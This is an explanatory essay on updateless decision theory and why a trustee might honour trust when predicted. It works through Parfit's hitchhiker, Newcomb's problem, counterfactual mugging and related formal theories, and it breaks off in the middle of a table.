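# Updateless decision theory and being predicted by those who trust you

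## What is the problem of being predicted by someone who trusts you?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent ought to choose, given what it wants and believes. Updateless decision theory (UDT), proposed by the computer engineer Wei Dai in 2009, is a decision theory in which an agent carries out the plan that looked best before it learned which situation it was in. UDT bears on trust because people often decide whether to trust someone by predicting what that person will do. A neighbour who lends a car, or a supplier who ships before payment, has usually predicted how the other party will act afterwards. The person who decides whether to extend trust in this way is the truster, and the person who can later return the favour is the trustee. Once the truster has acted, the trustee can honour the trust (give the expected return) or betray it (keep the benefit and give nothing). The problem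 arises when the trustee would gain more by betraying and the truster can see this.

### Parfit's stranded driver

The standard example comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit imagines that his car breaks down in a desert at midnight. The only other driver is a stranger. Parfit stops the stranger and offers a great reward for a lift home. He cannot pay on the spot, so he promises to pay on arrival.

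The deal fails because he is both transparent and "never self-denying". He is transparent because he cannot lie convincingly; a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away. "Never self-denying" is Parfit's term for someone who never does what he believes will be worse for himself. Once he is home, paying would be worse for him, so he knows that he would break the promise. The stranger can tell and leaves him to spend the night in the desert, even though he would rather have had the lift and paid for it.

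Nothing he does in the story is a mistake by his own standard. The harm comes from his disposition, the standing tendency to act in a certain way, which other people may try to read. Parfit considers the obvious way out, which is to decide, there in the desert, to keep the promise, since making that decision would get him home. He answers that the decision is not available. A man who knows that he never acts against his own interest knows that he will not pay, and nobody can decide to do what he knows he will not do. To make the decision sincerely he would already have to be a different sort of person, one willing to pay at a loss. (Parfit did not think this refuted the theory of rationality on which the stranded man's disposition is the rational one.)

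### The million-dollar version

Later versions raised the stakes and gave them dollar values. Alignment Forum's *Parfit's Hitchhiker* quotes an early retelling by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on decision theory and artificial intelligence, in which the traveller is close to death, the fare is $100, and the driver is Paul Ekman, a psychologist known for reading fleeting facial expressions. The figures now commonly used come from *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017). A hitchhiker is dying in the desert, and a driver offers to take her to the city only if she will withdraw $1,000 from a cash machine when they arrive and give it to him. He will have no way to enforce this, but he can detect lies with 99% accuracy. She values her life at $1,000,000. The dollar amounts stand for utility, meaning how much she values each outcome, so $1,000 always matters a thousandth as much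 to her as her life.

The driver is the truster and the hitchhiker is the trustee, who honours his trust by paying or betrays it by walking off. The driver is also a predictor, which is anyone or anything whose action depends on a forecast of what the agent will do. He is trying to find out her policy. A policy is a complete plan that assigns an action to every situation the agent might observe, so "promise in the desert, pay in town" is one policy and "promise in the desert, walk off in town" is another. Both include the promise, so he can't tell from the promise alone which policy she has.

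### Why both standard theories refuse to pay

Most decision theories rank acts by expected utility, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* defines as the probability-weighted average of the utilities of an act's possible outcomes. The probabilities have to depend on the act. In the encyclopedia's example, a student reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he does not study. He has forgotten that studying makes passing more likely.

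Theorists disagree about what kind of dependence should count. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the act that would be the best news, given what she now knows. Under causal decision theory (CDT), she chooses the act with the best expected causal effects, given what she now knows. The formulas differ in one place. Let the states Sᵢ be the ways the world might be that her act cannot influence, and let U be utility. Then, following Gallow, in *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, the value of an act A is:

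- EDT: Σ Pr(Sᵢ | A) × U(Sᵢ and A)
- CDT: Σ Pr(Sᵢ) × U(Sᵢ and A)

An evidential agent asks how likely each state is given that she performs the act, while a causal agent uses the unconditional probability of each state because her act does not cause it.

Now put the hitchhiker in town. The relevant state is whether the driver rescued her, and she can see that he did.

A causal agent at the cash machine reasons that the probability she has been rescued is 1 whatever she does now. Paying would leave her with $1,000,000 − $1,000 = $999,000, and walking off would leave her with $1,000,000, so she walks off.

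An evidential agent arrives at the same numbers through different reasoning. Before the rescue, learning that she was going to pay would have been excellent news, since people who pay tend to get lifts. Arbital's *Parfit's Hitchhiker* explains that once she sees she is in the city, paying would give her no further good news about being there. Given that she is in town, the probability that she was rescued is 1 whether she pays or refuses. Paying would tell her only that she is $1,000 poorer, so she also refuses.

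She loses out earlier, in the desert, because she can follow this reasoning in advance. When the driver asks whether she will pay, she cannot truthfully say yes. If she lies, he catches her 99 times in 100, which leaves her a 1% chance of a rescue worth $1,000,000, or $10,000 in expectation. An agent whose "yes" he believed would come out with $999,000 after paying him. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that both kinds of agent would do better if they could bind themselves to pay. A causal agent in the desert would gladly do so, since it would cause her rescue. But she has no way to bind herself, and she knows that once she reaches town she will decide not to pay.

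### Newcomb's problem, with closed and open boxes

The same structure appears in a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and that Nozick (1969) introduced to philosophy in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. A being has set out two boxes, and you have enormous trust in its power to predict your choices. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque. You may take only box B or take both. The being has already predicted your choice and filled the boxes accordingly. It put $1,000,000 in B if it predicted that you would take only B, and left B empty if it predicted that you would take both.

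Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. For an evidential agent, taking only B is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and taking both boxes is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, so she takes only B. A causal agent assigns some probability x to the million already being in B, and x does not depend on her choice. For her, taking only B is worth x × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever x is, so she takes both and usually finds B empty.

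Philosophers have never settled who is right. According to PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, 39% of the 1,071 philosophers who answered the question in 2020 accepted or leaned towards taking two boxes, and 31% towards taking one. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, counts 57 years of debate without consensus and argues for taking two boxes in any version that could be staged with present-day methods. One-boxers ask why two-boxers are not rich if they are so clever. David Lewis answered in *Why Aincha Rich* that the predictor had reserved the riches for people it expected to be irrational, so a rational person never had a million to take.

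Gallow retells the puzzle in a way that brings it closer to the hitchhiker's, because the payment comes after a benefit that was given on the basis of a prediction. An evil genius gives you a sealed envelope containing a cheque, which is yours to keep, and you then decide whether to hand her £1,000. Years ago she scanned your brain. If she predicted that you would pay, she wrote the cheque for £1,000,000; otherwise she wrote it for £1,000. Her predictions are right only 60% of the time. Evidential decision theory, one of the two standard theories, still recommends paying, because the expected gain is £599,400 from paying and £400,600 from keeping the money. Causal decision theory recommends keeping the money, because the cheque is already written.

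That recommendation depends on the envelope staying sealed. Once the evidential agent has read the figure inside, paying is no longer evidence about anything she doesn't know. In the equivalent version with boxes, both boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts the million in B if and only if it predicted that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. Yudkowsky and Soares credit this variant to Gary Drescher's 2006 work, though Greene's *Success-First Decision Theories* (2018) finds it in an earlier paper by Allan Gibbard and William Harper. A causal agent who sees two full boxes takes both, for the same reason as before. An evidential agent also takes both, because she can see the million and the only open question is whether she also gets the thousand. The predictor foresees this, so, as Greene observes, both agents tend to end up poor.

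Not everyone agrees that the evidential agent takes both boxes. *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories* (2023) contains a formal model of the transparent problem in which EDT still recommends one box. The recommendation can depend heavily on whether the predictor ever errs. If it never does, nobody sees a full box B and then takes both, so probabilities conditional on that combination are undefined and EDT has no expected value for taking both boxes. At 99% accuracy the combination is rare but possible, and EDT recommends taking both, which is the usual verdict.

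The transparent problem and the hitchhiker correspond part by part:

| | Transparent boxes | Hitchhiker |
|---|---|---|
| The predictor | The being who fills box B | The driver |
| What the predictor forecasts | Whether the agent will leave $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full | Whether the hitchhiker will pay $1,000 on finding herself in town |
| What a favourable forecast brings | $1,000,000 in box B | A rescue worth $1,000,000 |
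| What the agent knows when she chooses | Box B is full | She is in town |
| Giving up the thousand | Take only box B | Pay |
| Keeping the thousand | Take both boxes | Walk off |

The payoffs also match those in Newcomb's problem if the hitchhiker has only $1,000 in the bank and rescue is worth $1,000,000 to her. She ends up with $1,001,000 if she is rescued and doesn't pay, which corresponds to taking two full boxes; $1,000,000 if she is rescued and pays, which corresponds to taking only a full box B; and $1,000 if the driver leaves her, which corresponds to finding B empty and taking the thousand. The timing matches too. Neal stresses that the chooser must have ample time to think after the predictor has acted, since earlier thinking might influence the prediction, and the hitchhiker has the whole drive into town to think.

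The word "transparent" causes confusion here because it has two senses. When Parfit calls himself transparent, he means that other people can read him, whereas in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem the agent can see into the boxes. The hitchhiker's predicament is transparent in both senses. The driver can nearly always read her, and by the time she has to pay, she can see that he has already helped.

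Yudkowsky and Soares call the two problems precisely equivalent, and they find it odd that some philosophers would pay the driver yet take both boxes. They suspect this is partly because a hitchhiker who walks off without paying betrays someone who saved her life. That seems plausible, and it is a reason to be careful with the story. Readers may feel that the hitchhiker ought to pay out of gratitude, which would leave open whether a purely self-interested agent has any reason to pay. Arbital grants that most readers would keep their word because they are honest, and raises the question of whether they would still survive if they were not.

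### Only a forecast to go on

Most everyday trust has other supports, and any one of them removes the puzzle. Suppose the driver could sue and would do so four times in five, and a court would then make the hitchhiker pay the $1,000 plus $500 in costs. Walking off would cost her $1,200 on average, so a causal agent would pay the $1,000. Repeated dealings work in the same way. If she crosses this desert every month and he is the only driver, refusing to pay today may lose her a lift that she needs later. Reputation also gives her a reason to pay, if he can warn other drivers about her. In each case paying causes something she wants or prevents something she fears, so CDT recommends it without amendment. The driver can also rely on her interests instead of having to read her face.

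The hitchhiker's story removes these supports. In Arbital's version, the driver says he does not want the bother of taking her to small claims court. Neal sets a similar condition for Newcomb's problem, that only the money from a single episode counts. Participants have no motive to influence future predictions about them, and no concern for other participants or the predictor's wealth. Neal adds that this probably means nobody can take part twice. In the desert, the same condition means that the hitchhiker will never meet the driver again, that he will tell nobody, and that she does not care about his welfare.

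Such a driver has only his forecast of what she will do in town. Arbital notes that his motives are at least easy to understand, unlike those of the being who fills boxes with money in Newcomb's problem. He wants his $1,000, and he won't make the trip for someone he expects to keep it. So the hitchhiker's life depends on whether she is someone who will pay when paying can no longer benefit her. Once she is in town, CDT and EDT give her no reason to pay. The problem is whether she has some other reason, given that paying can't affect the driver's decision, which he has already made, or tell her anything about her rescue, which she knows has happened.

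## How does an updateless agent choose?

Under UDT, the hitchhiker at the cash machine works out which policy had the highest expected utility before she knew whether anyone would rescue her, then does what that policy prescribes for someone who has reached town. She does not decide based on what paying would bring her now.

### Dai's 2009 algorithm

Dai described the theory in August 2009 in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong. He did not yet call it UDT, as *Timeline of decision theory* notes. He asked readers to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm. The algorithm has access to its own source code, S, and a string of bits, X, which holds all of its memories and sensory data. It must return another string, Y, as its decision. Running S to see what it returns would not answer the question of what S should be.

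Suppose that S, given X, returns Y rather than Z. Any program that calls S with input X will then receive Y, and anyone who knows the rest of that program can work out what happens next. Programs that never call S also depend on this choice if they contain a different subroutine that always gives the same answers. Dai called these wider effects logical consequences. They rest on logical dependence, in which a decision and a prediction of it vary together because both follow from the same reasoning, without one causing the other.

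Dai treated the universe as another program, P, that runs S somewhere inside it, so a preference about the world becomes a preference about how P runs. The agent may not know which program its universe is, so S contains a list of candidates, P₁, P₂ and so on. An execution history Eᵢ is a complete record of how Pᵢ runs, and the utility function U assigns a number to each list of histories, E = ⟨E₁, E₂, …⟩.

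When X arrives, S goes through the possible outputs one by one. For each Y, a component that Dai called the "mathematical intuition" estimates how probable each list of histories would be if S returned Y on input X. Write that probability as P_Y(E). S then returns the Y that maximises

Σ P_Y(E) × U(E), summed over all E.

Dai did not explain how the mathematical intuition works. He described uncertainty about mathematics as an open problem and assumed for now that such a component exists.

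### Counterfactual mugging

Dai's first worked example was a puzzle that Vladimir Nesov had posed in March of the same year. Omega, a being who predicts people very reliably, tosses a fair coin. In Dai's version an AI starts with $100. If the coin lands heads, Omega asks for the $100. If it lands tails, Omega works out whether the AI would have paid on heads and, if so, adds $10,000 to the AI's balance. The coin has landed heads, and Omega asks for the money.

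Causal and evidential agents refuse. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, explain that once an agent has taken the heads result into account, paying is a pure loss. Dai's algorithm pays. Assume that Omega never errs and that utility equals the final balance:

| What S returns on "heads" | Balance if heads | Balance if tails | Expected balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give $100 | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
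| Keep $100 | $100 | $100 | $100 |

Paying can be worthwhile even if Omega's predictions are far from perfect. The AI pays only on heads, so paying costs it $50 on average, and each percentage point that paying adds to the chance of a favourable prediction is worth $50 on average. So the AI should pay if doing so raises that chance by more than one percentage point.

The AI knows that the coin landed heads, because "heads" is the input it received, but it still gives the tails column a weight of one half. An agent who updated in the standard Bayesian way would set the probability of tails to zero, but Dai's algorithm has no such step. If S finds that some programs never call it with input X and don't depend on its output in any other way, it can leave them out, because they contribute the same amount to the sum whatever it returns. It can't leave out the tails branch, because Omega's prediction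 there depends on what S returns on "heads".

The agent still responds to evidence. In another of Dai's examples, an urn holds five red and five white balls. Before each draw the AI states a probability that the next ball will be red, and it scores the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that appears. It maximises its average score over all possible orders by stating the share of red among the remaining balls. In Dai's sample run the first two balls are red, and the AI's stated probability falls from 0.5 to 0.44 and then to 0.375, just as a Bayesian's would. Nobody in other possible sequences of draws reacts to what the AI would say in this one. In the hitchhiker's case, the truster reacts to what she would do in town, which affects her chance of being left in the desert.

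### The 2010 repair

Six months later Dai found a fault. He had often talked as though his algorithm searched for the best complete function from inputs to outputs, but he had actually specified a search for the best output to the one input at hand. He had assumed that the first would follow from the second. (A comment on *UDT1.01*, a 2024 series of posts by the pseudonymous researcher Diffractor, quotes his explanation.)

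Dai's counter-example has two copies of one agent, who differ only in that one receives the number 1 and the other the number 2. Each must answer A or B without communicating, and each wins a prize, say $10, only if their answers differ. Copy 1 has to estimate what copy 2 will answer if copy 1 answers A. Logical dependence does not help her, because what S returns on 1 does not fix what it returns on 2. If she finds no reason to favour either letter, neither will copy 2. If both then settle ties alphabetically, both answer A and win nothing. A mathematical intuition that happened to predict B from copy 2 would lead copy 1 to the right answer, but the 2009 algorithm, now called UDT1, has no rule for producing that prediction.

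The revised version, UDT1.1, evaluates complete mappings. Two of the four mappings here win: "A on 1, B on 2" and "B on 1, A on 2". Both copies run the same search and break the tie by the same rule, so they choose the same mapping. Each copy looks up her own number only after making that choice.

The fault can occur without a tie. Demski and colleagues describe an agent who must press a red or a green button, then has its memory erased, hears that this is the second round, and presses again. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks the chance of green in the other round is g, green is worth $10 × g and red is worth $5 × (1 − g), so a UDT1 agent presses red whenever g is below one third. If it holds that belief in both rounds, it presses red twice, which makes the belief correct, and earns $5 instead of $10. Diffractor compares the agent's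 possible selves to players in a game with the same goal. Such players can still get stuck at an outcome that no player can improve by changing only her own move.

Tyrrell McAllister later wrote out both versions formally. For UDT1.1, McAllister, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, lets f stand for a mapping from every possible input to an output, which is to say a policy. The mathematical intuition becomes a function M(f, E), the probability that the histories E would occur if the algorithm implemented f. The expected utility of a policy is

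EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) U(E), summed over all E.

The algorithm finds the policy f* with the highest expected utility. When it receives an input X, it returns f*(X). The search for f* doesn't use any input, so the agent could complete it once, store the result, and then only look up the output for each input.

### The hitchhiker's policies

The hitchhiker may receive two relevant inputs, the driver's request for a promise and the sight of the town. With two possible responses to each, he has four policies. We assign a value of zero to being left in the desert and assume that the driver misjudges 1% of honest travellers and 1% of liars.

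| Policy f | Probability in M that he drives her | Utility if he does | EU(f) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise, then pay | 0.99 | $999,000 | $989,010 |
| Promise, then walk off | 0.01 | $1,000,000 | $10,000 |
| Refuse to promise, but pay if in town | 0 | $999,000 | $0 |
| Refuse to promise, and walk off if in town | 0 | $1,000,000 | $0 |

The best policy is to promise and then pay. When she reaches town, she receives the input "in town", looks up the entry for it, and pays, since her arrival doesn't change any of the figures.

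The driver's skill as a predictor enters the calculation only through M, in the second column, and nothing in the table represents his kindness or the moral force of a promise. The hitchhiker's reason to honour his trust is therefore exactly as strong as the connection between her policy and his forecast. If he could not predict her choice at all, and drove half of those who promised to pay regardless of their intentions, paying would be worth $499,500 and walking off $500,000, so the updateless hitchhiker would walk off.

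Her $979,010 advantage from paying can be split into a loss of $990, which is the fare multiplied by the 99% chance of having to pay it, and a gain of $980,000 from a 98-point increase in her chance of rescue. *UDT1.01* calls the loss a causal effect of her decision and the gain a "retrocausal" effect. Diffractor uses "retrocausal" to mean an effect on what happened earlier, through someone who was predicting her. The word does not imply that anything travels back in time. Yudkowsky and Soares stress the same point about their own theory, in which the agent does not believe that any signal passes from her act to the earlier prediction.

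In counterfactual mugging, paying has what Diffractor calls an "acausal" effect, an effect on a branch the agent is not in. The AI that pays on heads will never receive the $10,000, whereas the hitchhiker who pays in town has already been rescued. Someone who finds the AI's payment absurd might still accept the hitchhiker's. But Dai's formula treats the two cases the same way, adding up utility over all branches.

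### Policies, priors and logical dependence

UDT combines three ideas, and an agent could accept some without the others. An updateless agent chooses among policies instead of single acts. She judges them by her prior, the probabilities she held before the present observation. When she considers what would follow from a choice, she includes what depends on it logically as well as what it causes.

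Choosing among policies is not enough to make the hitchhiker pay. If she judges "promise, then pay" and "promise, then walk off" by what she now knows, including that she is already in town, she walks off, just as a causal agent would. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) make the general point that an agent must both choose a decision rule and stop conditioning on its observations if it is to act as it would have wanted to bind itself to act. They call an agent "updateless" only if it does both.

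Two things can be logically dependent even if neither affects the other. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both computing 6288 + 1048. Someone who sees 7336 on one can be fairly sure the other shows the same. If both calculators are pink, however, that is a coincidence, because buying a green one in place of the first would leave the second pink. A good predictor resembles the second calculator because he has worked through the agent's own reasoning.

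Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory (FDT) depends on this idea. An FDT agent chooses as though she were fixing the output of her decision procedure wherever anyone computes it, including in a predictor's head. She uses her observations to identify which output she is fixing, but not to rule out the other branches. In the problem with two transparent boxes, she sees that both are full and considers what the function "my choice on seeing two full boxes" should return. If it returns "take one", the predictor has probably filled box B, and her expected winnings are $990,010. If it returns "take both", the predictor has probably left B empty, and her expected winnings are $11,000. (Both figures assume that she takes both boxes whenever she finds B empty.) So she takes one box, even though she can see that taking both would give her an extra thousand dollars.

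Yudkowsky's earlier timeless decision theory already took logical dependence into account, and Dai wrote his post partly because he did not expect Yudkowsky to publish the theory soon. In its original form, timeless decision theory still updated on observations, so an agent following it refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging. FDT does not update, and it differs from UDT mainly in how the agent evaluates a supposition about her own output. UDT's usual formulas condition on the supposition, as evidential decision theory does, while FDT treats it as an intervention in a model of the world, as causal decision theory does. Yudkowsky and Soares's published equation selects one output at a time, as UDT1 does. They say that they prefer a version that selects whole policies, but that the difference does not affect the problems in their paper.

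Updatelessness is therefore independent of the old dispute between causal and evidential theorists. MacDermott and colleagues show this with formulas in which D is the agent's act, D̃ is her decision rule, Obs is what she has observed, and "do" marks a variable that she imagines setting from outside:

- EDT: E[U | D, Obs], and its updateless version: E[U | D̃]
- CDT: E[U | do(D), Obs], and its updateless version: E[U | do(D̃)]

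FDT uses the same formula as updateless CDT, but in a model whose arrows stand for logical as well as physical dependence. A sixth theory, updateful FDT, is the version that does update. MacDermott and colleagues compare all six on three problems, including a prisoner's dilemma between two agents with identical source code. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of this dilemma, each agent gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing.

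| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Identical twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| Updateful FDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

The transparent boxes match the hitchhiker's problem, so "one box" in that column means paying the driver. An agent pays under all three updateless theories and under none of the others. A committed causal theorist could therefore keep her view of causation and still pay if she chose policies by her prior.

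An updateless causal agent would not pay every driver, though. If the driver reads her face, the brain state that makes her a payer also causes the signs he reads, so her policy causally affects his forecast. If he instead bases his forecast on someone who reasons exactly as she does, nothing about her causes it, and she leaves without paying for the same reason that she defects against her twin. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes a similar case, in which a blackmailer predicts an AI from a stolen copy of its original code. The present AI's policy has no causal influence on the copy, so an updateless causal AI pays the blackmailer. To see that refusing is better, it would have to take into account that the prediction depends logically on its policy.

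Being updateless does not always mean paying. *UDT1.01* describes a homeowner whose house has a 1% chance of a termite infestation that would cost $10,000. Omega, who is honest, writes to her that either the house has termites or she will send Omega $100, but not both. An evidential agent who updates on the letter pays, since paying would mean that the house has no termites. But a homeowner's policy affects only whether the letter comes, not whether the house has termites. People with a policy of paying get the letter 99% of the time and lose $199 on average, including termite damage, while people with a policy of refusing get it 1% of the time and lose $100 on average. An updateless evidential agent compares those averages and refuses.

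### What the theory leaves undefined

Dai has since become doubtful about his theory. In 2023, in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, he wrote that he was not sure UDT was even on the right track, and that its main result might be to show how many problems decision theory has. He listed seven, and knew of no definitive solution to any of them:

- Values that refer to oneself ("indexical" values) are not stable under reflection, and UDT avoids the difficulty by assuming that the agent has none.
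- Agents may race to commit themselves first, and the race extends to the order in which they think things through.
- UDT turns disputes about how to reason from one's own existence into differences of preference, without explaining where those preferences come from.
- In a population made up mostly of UDT agents, a few unidentified causal agents do better than the rest.
- Game theory becomes more confusing in general than it is for causal agents.
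- UDT assumes that an agent can read its own source code, and human beings can't read theirs.
- Nobody has settled how to define conditionals or counterfactuals about logical facts, or whether the definitions would lead to reasonable decisions.

The last of these affects every row of the hitchhiker's table. M has to give probabilities for what would happen under each policy, but the hitchhiker's decision procedure is a fixed piece of reasoning that will select only one. Supposing that it selects another means supposing something mathematically false, much like supposing that 6288 + 1048 is 3159. Such a supposition is called a logical counterfactual. Yudkowsky and Soares require a correct map of the logical dependences as an input to FDT, and call obtaining one perhaps the largest open problem for the theory. They take some comfort from how easily mathematicians reason about what would follow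 if an unproved conjecture were false. MacDermott and colleagues see a deeper gap, which is that an investigator can learn what causes what by assigning acts at random and watching the results, but nobody can yet say, even in principle, what the corresponding experiment for logical dependence would be.

One attempt to close the gap uses formal proofs. Soares and Fallenstein describe a version of UDT that goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst, looking for a proof that some policy leads to each one. In the hitchhiker case, with a driver who never errs, the best outcome is to ride into town and keep the money, but no proof shows that either policy leads to it. The next best is to ride into town and pay. There is a proof that paying leads to this outcome, so the procedure selects paying.

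With a driver who is right 99% of the time, neither policy provably leads to any particular outcome, and the search fails. The procedure can also go wrong when it evaluates some other, very simple agent. Take a hitchhiker whose program is the single instruction "pay". The procedure can prove that she does not walk off. In standard logic a false assumption implies everything, so it can also prove that if she walks off, she rides into town and keeps her money. It therefore selects walking off as her best policy. Soares and Fallenstein cite a result by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen that the procedure does not make this mistake about itself, because if it ever proved that it would not choose some policy, it would then choose that policy, which is a contradiction. The result leaves open what it means to ask how things would have gone for the simple agent if she had walked off.

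#### The choice of prior

An agent with a bad prior may choose a bad policy. Diffractor complains that UDT1.1 relies on a prior that already contains an enormous amount of information about the world, with no account of where it came from. Searching for the best policy is also infeasible in practice. With two possible observations and two possible actions at each of ten steps, the agent could face 1,023 situations, which gives 2¹⁰²³ possible policies, or about 10³⁰⁸. No shortcut works in general, because an environment could reward one policy and punish all the rest.

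In *UDT1.01*, Diffractor gives up searching for the single best policy, restricts the theory to simpler environments, and looks for an algorithm that improves one action at a time until it reaches a policy that is probably good enough. In *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea*, the value of an action has a causal, a retrocausal and an acausal part, plus an unexpected fourth part that corrects for an earlier self's belief that the later self will overlook the special power of early commitments. An agent who thinks that predictors rarely matter can limit how much the three parts other than the causal one influence her. Diffractor planned ten posts, with the algorithm in the eighth, but the Alignment Forum's page for the series lists only the first five.

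Demski and colleagues face a sharper form of the problem of the prior because they want a theory for agents who are also uncertain about mathematics. An agent that has not had time to think may believe almost anything about mathematics, and it would be foolish to stay bound by plans made in that state. They suggest that the agent should act as if it had updated whenever doing so is an advantage, and they illustrate this with a biased coin. Omega plays counterfactual mugging for $10 against $100, and first lets the agent watch some practice tosses. If Omega forecasts what the agent would do after those particular tosses, the agent should use them to estimate the bias, and pay if the chance of heads is below 10/11. If Omega rewards the agent for its overall tendency to pay, across all the practice tosses it might have seen, the agent should ignore them and pay. How much the agent should learn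 from the evidence therefore depends on how much of it went into the forecast, and a trustee would likewise need to know how much of her evidence went into her truster's prediction.

*Understanding Trust* also contains the most developed formal results on UDT's stability. Demski and colleagues count an agent as trusting its later self if it would not choose to modify that self when given the chance. They prove that a UDT1.1 agent never strictly prefers a policy that includes modifying itself, as long as its rewards depend on how it behaves and not on how it arrives at that behaviour. So the updateless hitchhiker has no use for a device that would force her to pay, whereas the causal hitchhiker would buy one. The proof is short, because for every policy with a self-modification there is another that produces the same behaviour without it. They find it unsatisfying because a realistic agent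 can't settle everything in one calculation at the start. Their theorem for UDT1 allows the agent to be ignorant of its own later choices, but it needs strong assumptions, including that the agent knows how good its best option will be before it knows which option that is.

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning for agents whose world is too complicated for any of their hypotheses to describe fully, may avoid some of these difficulties. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Vanessa Kosoy said that UDT had never received a full mathematical form, and that infra-Bayesianism, her own theory, basically solves Newcomb's problem, counterfactual mugging and the other problems UDT was invented for.

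#### Selfish values

The first item on Dai's list matters most for trust between people, because the hitchhiker is selfish. UDT's utility function takes whole histories of the world as input. It can express the wish that a certain person survive, if an outside description identifies that person, but not the wish that *I* survive, whoever I turn out to be.

Suppose a selfish woman is about to enter a machine that will make two of her. She does not know which copy she will be, so she would like each copy to give up $10 whenever that gives the other $20. She then wakes as copy 1 and has the chance to do this. If she still cares only about herself, she now wants to keep the $10, because the $20 would go to someone else. Her values have not changed in any ordinary sense, but "me" now refers to only one of the copies, so the policy she approved of no longer serves what she wants.

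With a single hitchhiker, the translation is easy. Let U measure the survival and wealth of the woman who broke down at that spot in the desert, across every way her story might have gone. The table then needs no changes, and she pays. But this assumes she is selfish in a particular way. At the cash machine, she must still give weight to how that woman would have fared in histories where the driver left her behind, although she knows that none of them happened. If she cares only about the person now holding the money, her utility function differs from the one used to select the policy. Diffractor describes updating agents this way, treating their possible selves as players who each care only about their own branch.

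UDT gives the hitchhiker a reason to pay if her self-interest covers all the lives she might have had. Dai thinks humans seem to have narrower values than this, and he left open what to do about it.

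## Is being trusted by another person a case of Newcomb's problem?

The hitchhiker's driver is an exceptionally good judge of people, and few favours are worth a thousand times what it costs to return them. Some writers nevertheless think that her situation differs only in degree from that of anyone whom another person has decided to trust. Andrew Critch, a mathematician who works on AI safety, argues for this in *Deserving Trust / Grokking Newcomb's Problem*. Nate Soares, co-author of functional decision theory, makes a broader claim in *Newcomblike problems are the norm*, which is that most decisions involving other people have the structure of Newcomb's problem. Put together, their argument runs as follows:

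1. Before offering you an opportunity, the truster reasoned about what you would do with it.
2. That reasoning tracked how you decide. If you had been going to decide differently, the truster would probably have reached a different forecast.
3. The offer depended on the forecast.
4. So you should judge your present choice with its effect on the offer included.

The first three steps are factual claims that may be true of one truster and false of another. The conclusion is a recommendation, so it also needs a principle of choice. UDT supplies one, but causal and evidential agents can accept all three claims and still betray the truster. Critch also has a separate argument for the conclusion, which depends on being unsure whether you are the real chooser or one the truster is imagining.

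### What other people can tell

Soares draws his evidence from ordinary social life. People form first impressions almost instantly, perhaps even from still photographs, and they read fleeting facial expressions that nobody fully controls. They usually get to know someone before choosing them as an employee, flatmate or business partner. When Soares worked at Google and needed half a dozen team leads to approve a project, he pitched it slightly differently to each of them, based on what he thought would appeal to that person.

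Soares calls a situation Newcomblike when information about what you will decide leaks out and other people act on it. The information can be quite unreliable, as long as it correlates with what you eventually do and you would have given different signs if you had been going to act differently.

He illustrates this with a job interview. A candidate who seems confident gets a job worth $100,000, whether he then acts boldly or timidly. A candidate who seems shy gets nothing if he acts timidly, and if he acts boldly the interviewer laughs at him, which is as bad for him as losing $10. People seem confident if they know they will act boldly, and shy if they know they will act timidly. During the interview, a causal agent reasons that the interviewer has already formed an impression of him, so boldness cannot win him the job and might get him laughed at. He therefore acts timidly. Because he knew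 he would reason this way, he seemed shy from the start and does not get the job.

The candidate cannot tell what the interviewer thinks of him, so acting boldly would still be good news, and an agent following evidential decision theory would do it. But a trustee already has the benefit, so her position is closer to the version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, which Critch uses.

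According to the abstract of *Real-Life Newcomb Problems?*, cases in which the causal and evidential rules disagree are rare, and a decision-maker can often deal with them by changing some other part of the problem's description. This is compatible with most of what Soares says. He counts a situation as Newcomblike if other people use information about how you decide, but he grants that many such situations give CDT no trouble. Sometimes the information makes little difference to your payoffs, or a concern for reputation or a sense of honour or fairness already gives you enough reason to cooperate. The argument from prediction matters only in the remaining cases, which may well be rare.

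The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz writes in *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)* that it doesn't matter whether Newcomb problems could easily arise, as long as we clearly understand what one would involve. That seems right for the theory of rational choice, but someone who wants to know how to treat the people who trust her also needs to know how often the argument applies.

### A predictor who is right by design one time in ten

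Some people would leave the $1,000 behind if the predictor were perfect, but not if he were fallible. When they see a full box, they assume the predictor has made a mistake and take everything. Critch responds with the example of a predictor who forecasts perfectly 10% of the time and at random the other 90%, whatever the chooser is like. Critch notes that 10% of $1,000,000 is still far more than $1,000.

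To work out the totals, suppose a random forecast fills the large box half the time and the chooser takes the $1,000 whenever that box is empty.

| Policy | Perfect forecast (10%) | Random forecast, box full (45%) | Random forecast, box empty (45%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
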